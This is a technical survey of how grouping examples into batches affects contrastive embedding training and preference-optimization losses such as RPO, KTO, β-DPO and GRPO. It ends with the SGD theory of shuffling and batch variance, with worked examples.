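Since similar negatives dominate the loss, an encoder should learn more per update from a batch full of them. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, gave early support for this by reweighting the negatives within ordinary random batches. On the image dataset STL10, an encoder trained with more weight on similar negatives took 60 epochs to match the accuracy that the baseline reached in 400. But reweighting can only use the negatives already in the batch, and later methods changed the batches themselves.

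The most direct way to make a batch harder is to pick an example and fill the batch with its nearest neighbours. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning* (Deuser, Hausenblas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with random batches on several image-search tasks, using embeddings saved during one epoch to build the next epoch's batches. The largest gain came on VIGOR, a dataset for matching street-level photographs to aerial images, in the version that tests the model on cities absent from training. The correct image ranked first for 36.1% of queries with random batches and 59.9% with nearest-neighbour batches. On another dataset, CVUSA, random batches already reached 97.7%, and nearest-neighbour batches added one percentage point.

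Comparing every pair of examples takes much more computation as datasets grow. Deuser and colleagues therefore reduce each embedding to a string of bits and look for strings that differ in few places. Each bit records which side of a random plane the embedding lies on. This approximate search kept most of the benefit on VIGOR, scoring 57.7%.

A second approach reorders the whole dataset. Sachidananda, Yang and Zhu (2023), in *Global Selection of Contrastive Batches via Optimization on Sample Permutations*, started from the gap between the full-batch loss and the loss that training actually uses. They proved that

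gap ≤ average over i of [ (largest s_ij in the dataset − smallest s_ij in i's batch) / τ ] + log(N/B)

For a given encoder and batch size, grouping can change only the smallest similarity inside each batch, and raising it tightens the bound. Finding the best arrangement is computationally intractable, so the method uses a sorting heuristic from 1969. It keeps only the highest similarities, treats them as links in a network, and sorts the examples so that linked ones are close together in a list. It then cuts the list into consecutive batches.

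This method changes how examples are grouped and ordered, but every example still appears once per epoch. It raised the average score on a code-search benchmark covering six programming languages from 74.4 to 76.6 out of 100, and reduced the gap between the two losses by 40% on the Ruby part. An epoch took 502 seconds, compared with 381 for random batches and 883 for random batches with one extra hard negative per query. Gains on sentence-similarity tasks were smaller, ranging from 0.05 to 1.03 points.

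### False negatives and BatchSampler

A query's nearest neighbour may be a correct match that nobody labelled as one. Two photographs of the same breed of dog are good matches, but InfoNCE treats any unlabelled match in the batch as wrong. These false negatives are so similar to the query that the softmax gives them more weight than almost any other negative. If one is an exact duplicate of the positive, the query's loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, however good the encoder becomes.

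Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *BatchSampler* as a compromise between random and nearest-neighbour batches. For each example, the method draws a random set of candidates, typically 500 or 1,000, and links the example to the most similar of them. A random walk then follows these links, returning to its starting point with a set probability, until it has visited enough examples to fill a batch. More candidates or more frequent returns make the batches more like nearest-neighbour batches.

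They compared this with random batches and with the same walk on a network that links each example to its true nearest neighbours. The first two columns give image-classification accuracy, and the third gives a score on judging how similar two sentences are.

| Batches | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.13 | 68.14 | 75.60 |
| Walk among nearest neighbours | 90.47 | 62.67 | 75.13 |
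| BatchSampler | 92.54 | 68.68 | 76.69 |

Batches containing only nearest neighbours scored even lower on the sentence task, at 72.31. In these experiments, a bad grouping lowered scores by up to 5.5 points, while the good one raised them by about one point at most.

False negatives are the likely reason. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about 10% of the negatives in a random batch belong to the query's own class. By the end of training, that share was over 22% in the nearest-neighbour network and about 13% with BatchSampler. The problem gets worse as the encoder improves, because a better encoder places members of a class closer together.

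Labels can prevent this. The data used by Deuser and colleagues identified which items belonged with each query, which probably explains why nearest neighbours helped them so much. Speaker recognition has the same advantage, because recordings of different speakers are true negatives however alike they sound. *Clustering-based hard negative sampling for supervised contrastive speaker verification* (2025) groups speakers with similar voices, fills a set share of each batch, such as 80%, from one of these groups, and draws the rest at random.

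### How B3 builds its batches

Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining*, combined hard batches with a filter for false negatives. B3 prepares all its batches before training starts:

1. A teacher, meaning an embedding model that has already been trained, ranks all items in a training dataset by their similarity to each query.
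2. The method discards the top of each ranking as probable false negatives. It drops 30 items for retrieval tasks and for locating objects in images, and 70 for questions about images. For classification it removes only the correct label.
3. It links each example to the next 100 in its ranking, which forms a sparse network of hard negatives.
4. A graph-partitioning program called METIS divides the network into clusters of K examples, keeping as many links as possible inside clusters.
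5. Each batch combines several clusters drawn at random. With K = 32, a batch of 512 contains 16 clusters.

The examples in a cluster are hard negatives for one another, and examples from other clusters are easier negatives. B3 needs no extra items in the batch, so an update takes the same amount of compute as with random batches.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested B3 on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 tasks that combine images and text. B3++, a version with five additional hard negatives per query, beat the previous best models by 2.9 points at about 2 billion parameters and by 1.3 points at about 7 billion. Those rivals differed in their data and base models. A more informative comparison used one 2-billion-parameter model, with batches of 1,024 throughout:

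| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random batches | 65.35 |
| Random batches plus five hard negatives per query | 67.14 |
| B3 | 67.87 |
| B3++ | 68.10 |

Regrouping alone raised the score by 2.5 points, more than adding hard negatives to random batches did, and adding them took about twice the computing time. The advantage of regrouping was much larger with small batches, exceeding 14 points at the low end of a range that started at 32. This is consistent with how the loss works, since a large random batch will contain some hard negatives by chance. Even with batches of 64, B3 beat the previous best 2-billion-parameter model, which had scored 65.2.

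The exact mixture of hard and easy negatives mattered less. In batches of 512, clusters of 8, 32 and 512 examples gave scores of 67.40, 67.58 and 67.28. A stronger teacher made no difference. Batches drawn at random from a single task did worse than B3 at every size tested, so grouping data by task alone does not explain the gain.

*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) independently tested eight contrastive training methods. It first tuned the learning rate and other settings of an ordinary model with random batches, which raised the MMEB score from 59.8 to 65.1, a larger gain than any of the eight methods later added. Under the tuned settings, B3 reached 69.0, but two newer ways of building batches, FALCON and HOBIT, scored 64.8 and 65.3, about the same as random batches.

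Li and colleagues conclude that hard batches help only when combined with false-negative filtering and mining hard negatives for individual queries. Removing any of the three from B3 lowered its score. Their B3 runs also took about 55% longer to train than the baseline, so we cannot credit the 3.9-point gain to grouping alone. It is also unclear why FALCON and HOBIT failed, since both try to avoid false negatives too. B3 relies on a fixed teacher, while the other two judge hardness with the model being trained, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference.

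### When hard negatives do harm

Even random batches contain false negatives if the dataset is small or narrow. Suppose each query has five unlabelled correct answers in a dataset of 1,000 items. In a random batch of 128, about half of the queries will have at least one of those answers as a false negative. If the dataset has a million items instead, the share falls to less than one query in a thousand.

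*Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents* (2025) describes a case with few items and several valid answers per query. It drops in-batch negatives and uses a loss on individually labelled pairs instead. For larger collections, the usual remedy is to filter the negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) accepts a hard negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. Any such filter will also remove some useful true negatives.

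Robinson and colleagues showed that much of the harm from very hard negatives comes from false negatives. In their standard setup, accuracy rose and then fell as they put more emphasis on similar negatives. When they used class labels to supply true positives, which their method needs to correct for false negatives, accuracy kept rising until it levelled off. Li and colleagues found that giving similar negatives extra weight in B3 lowered its score from 69.0 to 68.6, even though B3 already filters its negatives.

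Collapse is a more drastic failure, in which the encoder gives every input the same embedding. Deuser and colleagues trace it mainly to earlier work with the triplet loss, which compares a query with one positive and one negative:

triplet loss = max(0, distance to positive − distance to negative + g)

Here g is a fixed gap that training tries to maintain, say 0.2. Early in training, the positive might be at distance 0.9 and the hardest negative in the dataset at 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.8. If all embeddings were identical, both distances would be zero and the loss would be only 0.2. A model trained only on the hardest negatives can therefore lower its loss by collapsing all embeddings to a single point. With a typical random negative at distance 1.2, the loss is already zero and can't be lowered further.

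According to Deuser and colleagues, InfoNCE avoids this problem. A collapsed encoder has a loss of log B, or 4.85 in a batch of 128. Suppose the positive is at similarity 0.8, 31 negatives are at 0.9, and the other 96 are at 0. At τ = 0.1 the loss is 4.45, so collapse would raise it. If all 127 negatives were at 0.9, the loss would be 5.85 and collapse would lower it. The easy negatives in a mixed batch get almost no gradient, but because of them collapse no longer reduces the loss.

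### A test for other losses

Grouping matters so much in InfoNCE with in-batch negatives because the negatives come from the batch and the softmax concentrates the gradient on the hardest of them, though a loss can have one of these properties without the other.

| Loss | Do negatives come from the batch? | Do they compete in a softmax? |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with in-batch negatives | Yes | Yes |
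| Sigmoid contrastive loss | Yes | No |
| InfoNCE with a fixed list of negatives for each query | No | Yes |
| Standard DPO | No | Only a pair's own two responses |

The sigmoid loss, used in the image–text model SigLIP, scores each query–item combination in the batch separately and sums the results. A hard negative still gets more weight than an easy one, but it does not reduce the weight of the others. Grouping still determines which combinations enter the loss, and Lee and colleagues' theorem on fixed batches covers the sigmoid loss for suitable settings. If each query has a fixed list of negatives, the softmax may be just as sharp, but regrouping the queries leaves every term unchanged, so the loss is separable, like that of DPO.

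A simple check for an unfamiliar loss, including the few preference losses that use in-batch negatives, is to hold the model fixed, replace one example in the batch and see whether another example's gradient changes. If it doesn't, the grouping of examples can affect training only through the sequence of updates and the optimizer. If it does, replacing a random example with one very similar to the example whose gradient is being measured shows how strongly the loss concentrates on hard negatives.

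## Which preference losses make each example depend on the rest of its batch?

In several losses related to DPO, replacing one example in the batch changes the gradient of another. Some of these losses compare responses to different prompts. Others compute a statistic over the batch, such as an average margin, and use it to weight every example. The way examples are grouped into batches therefore changes their gradients with any optimizer and at any learning rate. The papers that introduced these losses did not regroup the same data to measure this effect, so predictions about particular groupings, such as batches of similar prompts, are based on the formulas.

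### RPO's contrast matrix

People often learn by comparing answers to similar questions, not just rival answers to the same one. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, built a loss on this idea. RPO compares every chosen response in a microbatch with every rejected one, so M pairs give an M × M matrix of comparisons. The diagonal holds the M ordinary DPO pairs. Every other entry sets a chosen response to one prompt against a rejected response to another:

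s_ij = ω_ij · ( r(x_i, y_c,i) − r(x_j, y_r,j) )

Here r is the implicit reward and ω_ij is a weight. The loss is the average of −log σ(s_ij) over the whole matrix. Yin and colleagues tried three ways of setting the weights, which always sum to 1 along a row:

- Uniform weighting gives every entry 1/M.
- Diagonal weighting gives a fixed share, such as 0.8, to the prompt's own rejected response and splits the rest equally.
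- Embedding weighting measures the similarity of the prompts with a small sentence-embedding model, then uses a softmax with temperature τ to favour rejected responses from similar prompts.

In a microbatch of two pairs with uniform weights, the total weight pushing a chosen response up depends partly on the other pair's rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has implicit reward 1 and its own rejected response has −1. If the other rejected response is at −3, the total weight is 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.12) = 0.19. If it is at +1 instead, the total is 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.50) = 0.38, about twice as large.

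RPO always scores a response under its own prompt. As in DPO, each comparison raises the probability of a chosen response and lowers that of a rejected one. Yin and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt about photosynthesis and another about sunlight and plant growth, and describe a poor answer to the second as also less suitable for the first. But the formula never evaluates the sunlight answer as a reply to the photosynthesis prompt. RPO therefore avoids the false negatives of contrastive learning, and the other pairs affect only how strongly it raises or lowers each response's probability.

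Even that effect nearly disappears at the first update, because all implicit rewards are zero and every σ(−s_ij) is therefore 0.5. Under uniform and diagonal weighting, the columns of the matrix sum to 1 as well as the rows, so the gradient reduces to the DPO gradient divided by M. Under embedding weighting, the columns need not sum to 1, so a rejected response whose prompt resembles many others gets a somewhat larger weight in the gradient. The batch matters more once training has made the implicit rewards differ.

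### The missing log Z(x)

Comparing across prompts raises a problem that DPO avoids. In the derivation of DPO, the reward R that the trained model implies is

R(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(R(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because the average covers all possible responses. When both responses answer the same prompt, the term β·log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. When they answer prompts x_i and x_j, the difference in rewards contains a leftover:

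β · ( log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j) )

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt raises β·log Z(x) by exactly c. The leftover term therefore reflects how high the rewards are overall for one prompt compared with another, and it can be as large as the reward differences the loss is meant to capture.

RPO drops it. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar values of Z, and that dissimilar prompts get so little weight that the error hardly matters. Neither half of the argument is fully convincing. The weight multiplies the whole comparison, so it shrinks the useful signal and the error in the same proportion. Unrelated prompts also keep a good deal of weight. With eight pairs and τ = 0.5, the setting Yin and colleagues used for paired data, a softmax over cosine distances gives:

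| The other seven prompts | Weight on the prompt's own rejected response | Weight on each other rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated (cosine 0) | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| One similar (cosine 0.8), six unrelated | 0.40 | 0.27 for the similar one, 0.05 for the rest |
| All similar (cosine 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Even when the prompts in a microbatch are unrelated, nearly half the weight goes to comparisons across prompts. Prompts with similar wording can also have different values of Z. For example, a sentence-embedding model may place two arithmetic questions close together even though the reference model nearly always solves one and nearly always fails the other.

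A better defence of omitting the leftover is that preference pairs never compare responses to different prompts, so the data contain no information about it. Without it, RPO compares how far a chosen response has risen above its reference probability with how far a rejected one has, which is reasonable. Every comparison pushes both responses in the right direction, so a wrong offset can only misallocate weight.

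### What the RPO experiments found

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 256 test prompts.

| Loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26 |
| RPO, uniform weights | 68.36 |
| RPO, diagonal weights (0.8) | 69.92 |
| RPO, embedding weights, unpaired data | 75.00 |
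| RPO, embedding weights, paired data | 78.52 |

Cross-prompt comparisons helped only when the weights favoured similar prompts. The best version of RPO won on 16 more prompts than DPO, while uniform weighting won on 10 fewer than DPO. These gaps are modest for a test of this size, where a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. RPO with paired data also beat DPO by 5 and 9 points on two Llama 2 models, but by only about 1 point on a summarization task.

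Part of the gain may come from a lower effective β. Because the weight sits inside the logistic function, a diagonal entry with weight 0.51 and β = 0.1 behaves like a DPO pair with β = 0.051. In the same experiments, DPO's win rate rose from 58.59% to 72.26% as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the lowest value tried. A DPO run at β = 0.05 would have been a useful control. A lower β cannot explain the entire gain, since uniform weighting reduces it further and did worse.

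The matrix covers only the pairs on one GPU, so its size depends on the microbatch. Win rates were 71.48% with two pairs per GPU, 74.60% with four, 74.61% with six and 78.52% with eight. Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to richer comparisons. The total batch may also have grown, since eight GPUs with two pairs each hold only 16 pairs, compared with 64 in the main runs.

Nobody compared similar-prompt microbatches with random ones, but comparing the paired and unpaired versions of RPO comes close to testing a different kind of grouping. The unpaired version shuffles chosen and rejected responses separately, so the two responses to a prompt rarely share a batch. It scored below the paired version in four of five comparisons, and on the smaller Llama 2 model it also scored below DPO. It also used a different temperature (0.75 instead of 0.5), so separating the pairs may not account for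 the whole difference.

If every microbatch held similar prompts, the table of weights implies that a pair's own rejected response would carry about 18% of its row's weight instead of 51%, and comparisons between related prompts would carry the rest. The ablation suggests that these comparisons are the useful ones, so RPO might gain from this grouping. But the effective β on each pair would also fall to about 0.018, and an experimenter would have to correct for that before attributing any gain to the grouping.

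### Rejected responses taken from the batch

A simpler way to involve other examples is to use their responses as wrong answers to this prompt. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this to train on ordinary example answers, without human preference data. Their loss has the same form as InfoNCE, but with implicit rewards in place of similarities:

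loss = −log( exp(r(x, y₁)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)) )

Here y₁ is the correct answer and the other responses are synthetic negatives. Feng and colleagues compared four kinds:

- batch negatives, which are the correct answers to other prompts in the batch;
- autoregressive negatives, which the model itself writes for the prompt;
- meanfield negatives, which are the correct answer with 15% of its tokens resampled;
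- truncation negatives, which are the correct answer cut off at a random point.

Some runs also ranked the negatives by their similarity to the correct answer and trained the model to reproduce the ranking.

Unlike RPO, this loss scores another prompt's answer under the current prompt, so false negatives are possible. It also weights negatives differently from InfoNCE in contrastive learning at the start of training. The model starts identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and, with 11 negatives, the softmax assigns each response a probability of 1/12. An absurd negative and a subtle one therefore get equal weight at first. The softmax gives the subtle one more weight only after training has lowered the absurd one's implicit reward.

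Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLlama-3B on about 7,500 instructions from the Dolly dataset and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' answers with the dataset's. After 200 steps, training with ranked autoregressive negatives reached a win rate of 64.3%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary next-token training. After 1,000 steps, training with a ranked mixture of three batch, five meanfield and three truncation negatives reached 60.8%, compared with 52.2% for next-token training. When the types were compared directly, with four negatives per prompt, batch and truncation negatives performed about equally and slightly better than meanfield ones.

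Batch negatives did less well at continuing Wikipedia text. Used alone, they gave a win rate of 45.5%, below the 50.8% of next-token training. Averaging the two models' parameters, with 90% of the weight on the next-token model, raised the win rate to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the negatives were too noisy because the model saw only the first 15% of each text. But batch negatives alone did better than next-token training on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text overall, scoring 0.610 against 0.524.

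*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard DPO loss to models that write chest X-ray reports, with one batch negative per example. For each image, the chosen response is the radiologist's report and the rejected one is a report drawn at random from the same batch of 64. The batch supplies the candidates for the rejected report, but once one is drawn, the loss term depends only on the image and the two reports.

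The experiments started from five trained models and measured quality with an inverted version of RadCliQ, a composite metric designed to match experts' preferences. Scores improved for all five models on two large test sets. For example, the strongest model, MAIRA-2, rose from 0.909 to 0.932 on MIMIC-CXR. On a third set, IU X-Ray, which has reports in a different style and was not used for DPO training, two models improved and three got worse. A radiologist reviewed 100 cases from one model and preferred the report generated after DPO in 33, preferred the one from before DPO in 7, and rated 60 as ties.

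The baselines are the starting models, not models given the same amount of extra supervised training, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the negatives. A more detailed report is also not always better. In one published example, the new report describes both a large effusion and a small to moderate one on the right side.

Neither study varied which examples shared a batch, though Samokhin and colleagues suggest studying other ways to choose the rejected report. With random batches, drawing the rejected report from the batch is almost the same as drawing it from the whole dataset. By analogy with contrastive learning, batches of similar prompts should make the negatives harder, but they would also produce more false negatives. For example, two healthy patients can have nearly interchangeable reports, and DPO would then train the model to prefer one radiologist's phrasing to another's.

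### KTO's reference point

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. In place of a paired response, KTO compares each response with a reference point that it gets from the microbatch.

In principle, the reference point measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Estimating that properly would require sampling new responses, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt with the next example's response, takes the average implicit reward of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

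b = max( 0, average of r(x_i, y_{i+1}) )

All examples in the microbatch share b, and the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. With the default settings, the weight on a response is

β · σ(r − b) · σ(b − r)

The weight is largest when the response's implicit reward equals b and decreases as the reward moves above or below b. The table gives the weight, without the factor β, for two responses.

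| Reference point b | Desirable response, r = 1 | Undesirable response, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.045 |

Raising b from 0 to 2 leaves the desirable response's weight unchanged and cuts the undesirable response's weight by a factor of more than four. Replacing one example changes two of the mismatched pairs, the one containing its prompt and the one containing its response. Those pairs are the only terms in the average for a microbatch of two, the smallest size that works, but just two of the 32 terms for a microbatch of 32.

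The reference point seems to help. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with and without it. Removing it lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Scores on two other benchmarks barely changed. Even without the reference point, KTO beat DPO, which scored 40.0% on GSM8K and 44.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the reference point accounts for less than half of KTO's advantage on those two benchmarks.

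That ablation removes the batch statistic but does not vary the examples used to compute it. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because the matched ones are often deliberately good or bad examples with extreme rewards. In a microbatch of similar prompts, a mismatched response may be a plausible answer, so its implicit reward could be nearly as extreme as a matched one's. A microbatch of similar prompts would then tend to have a high b if most responses were desirable, and a b of zero if most were undesirable. This is an inference, and it does not apply to every run. If the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, b quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that users can then fix it at zero.

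### A different β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues, where the two responses are often close in quality, and on a version with much weaker rejected responses. With close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. With the weaker rejected responses, a higher β tended to help.

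Their method therefore sets β afresh for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · ( 1 + α · (average margin in the batch − M₀) )

The margins use the base value β₀, usually 0.1. M₀ is a running average over recent batches, so β also depends on what the model has just trained on. α controls the strength of the adjustment. The table assumes α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1. Its last three columns give the DPO weight β·σ(−m) on a single pair, which depends on h, the pair's margin before multiplication by β.

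| Batch | Average margin | β | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 10 | Weight at h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.0003 |
| Typical | 1 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0018 |
| Hard | 0 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0067 |

Wu and colleagues describe a low β as permitting more assertive updates, which is true over a whole run with fixed β, because pairs saturate later and the model can move further from the reference. Within one update, though, a low β raises the weight only of pairs that the model already separates widely. An undecided pair gets only a quarter of the weight in the hard batch that it gets in the easy one. Adam does not cancel such differences between neighbouring batches, because its running averages span many batches.

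Wu and colleagues compared their batch-level β with an instance-level version that sets each pair's β from that pair's own margin. They replaced some of the dialogues with pairs that had weak rejected responses.

| Method | Win rate with 10% replaced | Win rate with 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.17 | 29.15 |
| Instance-level β | 49.18 | 16.82 |
| Batch-level β | 57.68 | 34.92 |

"β-DPO: Direct Preference Optimization with Dynamic β" concludes that setting β for each instance magnifies outliers, whereas averaging over a batch dampens them. The pattern held when separate reward models supplied the margins for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. With one of these reward models, SimPO scored 49.05 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with instance-level β and 54.86 with batch-level β, compared with 53.70 for SimPO alone.

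β-DPO also filters each batch. It gives every pair a probability that is highest when the pair's margin is near M₀, then samples 80% of the batch accordingly, which keeps about 51 pairs out of 64. A pair's chance of surviving therefore depends on its rivals in the batch. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO won 51.51% of comparisons, filtering alone 53.42%, the changing β alone 55.19%, and both together 57.07%. On the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, filtering helped more than the changing β did.

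*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) criticizes both parts. The filter discards pairs that may be useful, and a batch of mixed pairs gets a compromise β that may suit few of them. β can even become negative, and the loss then trains the model to prefer rejected responses. With α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, that happens when the average margin falls below −0.67. A random batch of 64 would rarely have an average that low, but a batch of mislabelled or very hard pairs might.

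Rho's alternative trains a reward model first and uses its margins to weight each pair separately, so the loss is separable. On a summarization task with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it beat β-DPO by 2.2 to 11.3 points (wins minus losses), depending on the sampling temperature. Such adjustments can apparently be kept stable without averaging over a batch. The separate reward model can't fully explain this, since Wu and colleagues' instance-level β also used one and did badly. The difference may be that Rho's weights are bounded and revert to 1 for pairs with very negative margins.

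Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of pairs in the dataset but not how those pairs were grouped into batches. With random batches, β would not vary much. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 2, the average margin over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, and at α = 0.6 about 95% of batches would have a β between 0.07 and 0.13. Sorting pairs by difficulty would make that range much wider and fit each batch's β better to its pairs. β-DPO may therefore be unusually sensitive to grouping by difficulty, but it is not known whether hard batches would benefit from their smaller updates.

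GAPO, a preference-optimization method from 2026, uses a perturbation in its loss that several pairs can share. In an ablation, sharing one perturbation across 4 or 8 pairs helped, but sharing it across 16 hurt. The ablation varied how many pairs shared a perturbation, not which ones.

### Groups in GRPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method, best known from the training of DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a reward function scores them. The advantage of a response determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

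A(y) = ( R(y) − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses a small example to prove that this makes GRPO fundamentally different from DPO. In the example, four responses to one prompt, a to d, have rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | A(a) | A(b) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
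| a, b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.425 | about 0.45 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

(Without rounding the standard deviation, the last difference is 0.91.) Any loss equivalent to DPO must treat the same two responses the same way in every group, so neither method's formula can be rewritten as the other's.

The sign of b's advantage also changes, so training pushes b down when the group contains only a and b, but up when it also contains c and d. In a group of two, the advantages always differ by 2.0 unless the rewards are equal, so a response that scores 0.99 against 1.00 gets the same advantage as one that scores 0 against 1.

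Gaikwad puts RLOO, a related method, in the same category. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. With G responses, the advantages of a and b differ by their reward difference times G/(G − 1). This gap is 0.8 in the group of two and 0.53 in the group of four. It depends on the group's size but not on the other responses' rewards, so GRPO's gap depends on those rewards only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

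Gaikwad calls the responses to one prompt a "batch", but a batch usually contains many such groups, for example 64 prompts with eight responses each. In GRPO, moving a prompt and all its responses to another batch leaves every advantage unchanged, so putting similar prompts in the same batch doesn't affect the advantages. It would in a variant that computes the standard deviation over the whole batch.

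The mix of prompts still affects how much of a batch is useful. If all the responses to a prompt have the same reward, their advantages are all zero and they add nothing to the policy gradient. This is common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For eight independent responses, each correct with probability p, the chance of identical rewards is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of a correct answer | Groups with identical rewards | Active groups in a batch of 64 |
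|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 63.5 |
| 90% | 43% | 36.4 |
| 99% | 92% | 4.9 |

Very hard prompts have the same problem as very easy ones, since a 1% success rate gives the same figures as 99%. Inactive groups dilute the gradient much as saturated pairs do in DPO, and under Adam the dilution may not average out across batches. A batch with five active groups has a much noisier gradient than one with 60, and spreading the easy prompts evenly across batches would avoid having so few active groups in one batch. Gaikwad's proof covers changes to the responses within a group and includes no training runs with different groupings of prompts.

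## What does the theory of stochastic gradient descent predict about order and diversity?

The standard DPO loss averages a separate term for each preference pair, so how pairs are grouped into batches can affect training only through the sequence of updates and the optimizer. The theory of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) covers such sequences for any loss that averages over examples. It predicts that diverse batches give less noisy updates, and that much of the noise cancels by the end of a shuffled epoch. Its strongest results on order assume many epochs, but DPO often runs for only one.

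### Independent draws, shuffling, sorting and clustering

The textbook analysis assumes that every batch is a fresh random sample from the whole dataset. *Towards Sustainable Learning* (Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) sets out the consequences. The batch gradient is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible batches equals the gradient on the full dataset. Its variance is σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the individual gradients and B is the batch size. With lower variance, training needs fewer updates to reach a given accuracy, as long as batches are not too large.

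Training software usually shuffles the data instead of drawing examples independently, so the batches in an epoch never overlap, as *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) points out. Independent draws would miss about 37% of the examples over the same number of updates and repeat many of the others.

A single batch from a shuffled dataset is statistically almost the same as a batch of independently drawn examples. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) proves that shuffling multiplies the variance of the batch gradient by (N − B)/(N − 1), where N is the number of examples and B is the batch size. With 60,000 pairs and batches of 128, this reduces the variance by 0.2%. But shuffling also makes the batches within an epoch depend on each other. If the early batches happen to contain too many hard pairs,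 the later ones must contain too few, so their errors tend to cancel.

Sorting removes this advantage within the epoch, because every batch is biased and neighbouring batches are biased in the same direction. Clustering fills each batch from one group and then shuffles the batches. The batch gradients still average out to the full gradient, but the examples in a batch resemble one another, so the σ²/B formula for gradient variance doesn't hold.

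### The variance of a batch gradient

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large clusters. The gradient for one parameter averages +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each. The overall mean is 0 and the total variance is 2, half within the clusters and half between them.

| Batch of 32 | Calculation | Variance | Size of a random batch with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
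| Balanced (16 from each cluster) | 1/32 | 0.031 | 64 |
| Random | 2/32 | 0.063 | 32 |
| Single-cluster | 1 + 1/32 | 1.03 | about 2 |

Random sampling divides the between-cluster part of the variance by 32. Balancing removes that part entirely, while clustering leaves it undivided. In this example, the best grouping halves the variance of a random batch and the worst multiplies it by more than 16. Larger batches widen the gap. At B = 128, a random batch has a variance of 0.016, while a single-cluster batch still has 1.01.

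Balancing batches by topic, source or difficulty lowers the variance only to the extent that gradients differ systematically between the categories. With cluster means of +0.1 and −0.1, the three variances are 0.0313, 0.0316 and 0.041, so balancing barely lowers the variance.

### What remains after a full epoch

A noisy update does little harm if a later one reverses it. A model with one parameter θ can illustrate how much of the noise remains. Its loss on each example is (θ − c)²/2, where c is +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other. Training starts at the best value of θ, which is 0, and an epoch has 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

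| Batches | θ after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 |
| Single-cluster, strictly alternating (+1 first) | −0.003 |
| Single-cluster, shuffled | typically within 0.018 of 0 |
| Single-cluster, drawn independently | typically within 0.066 of 0 |
| Single-cluster, sorted (all +1 first) | −0.156 |

Here, "typically" means within one standard deviation. Independent draws do worse than shuffling because they rarely produce exactly 50 batches of each kind. Shuffling guarantees equal numbers, so the only remaining error comes from the order of the batches. Later batches have slightly more influence because each update shrinks the effect of earlier ones by 1%.

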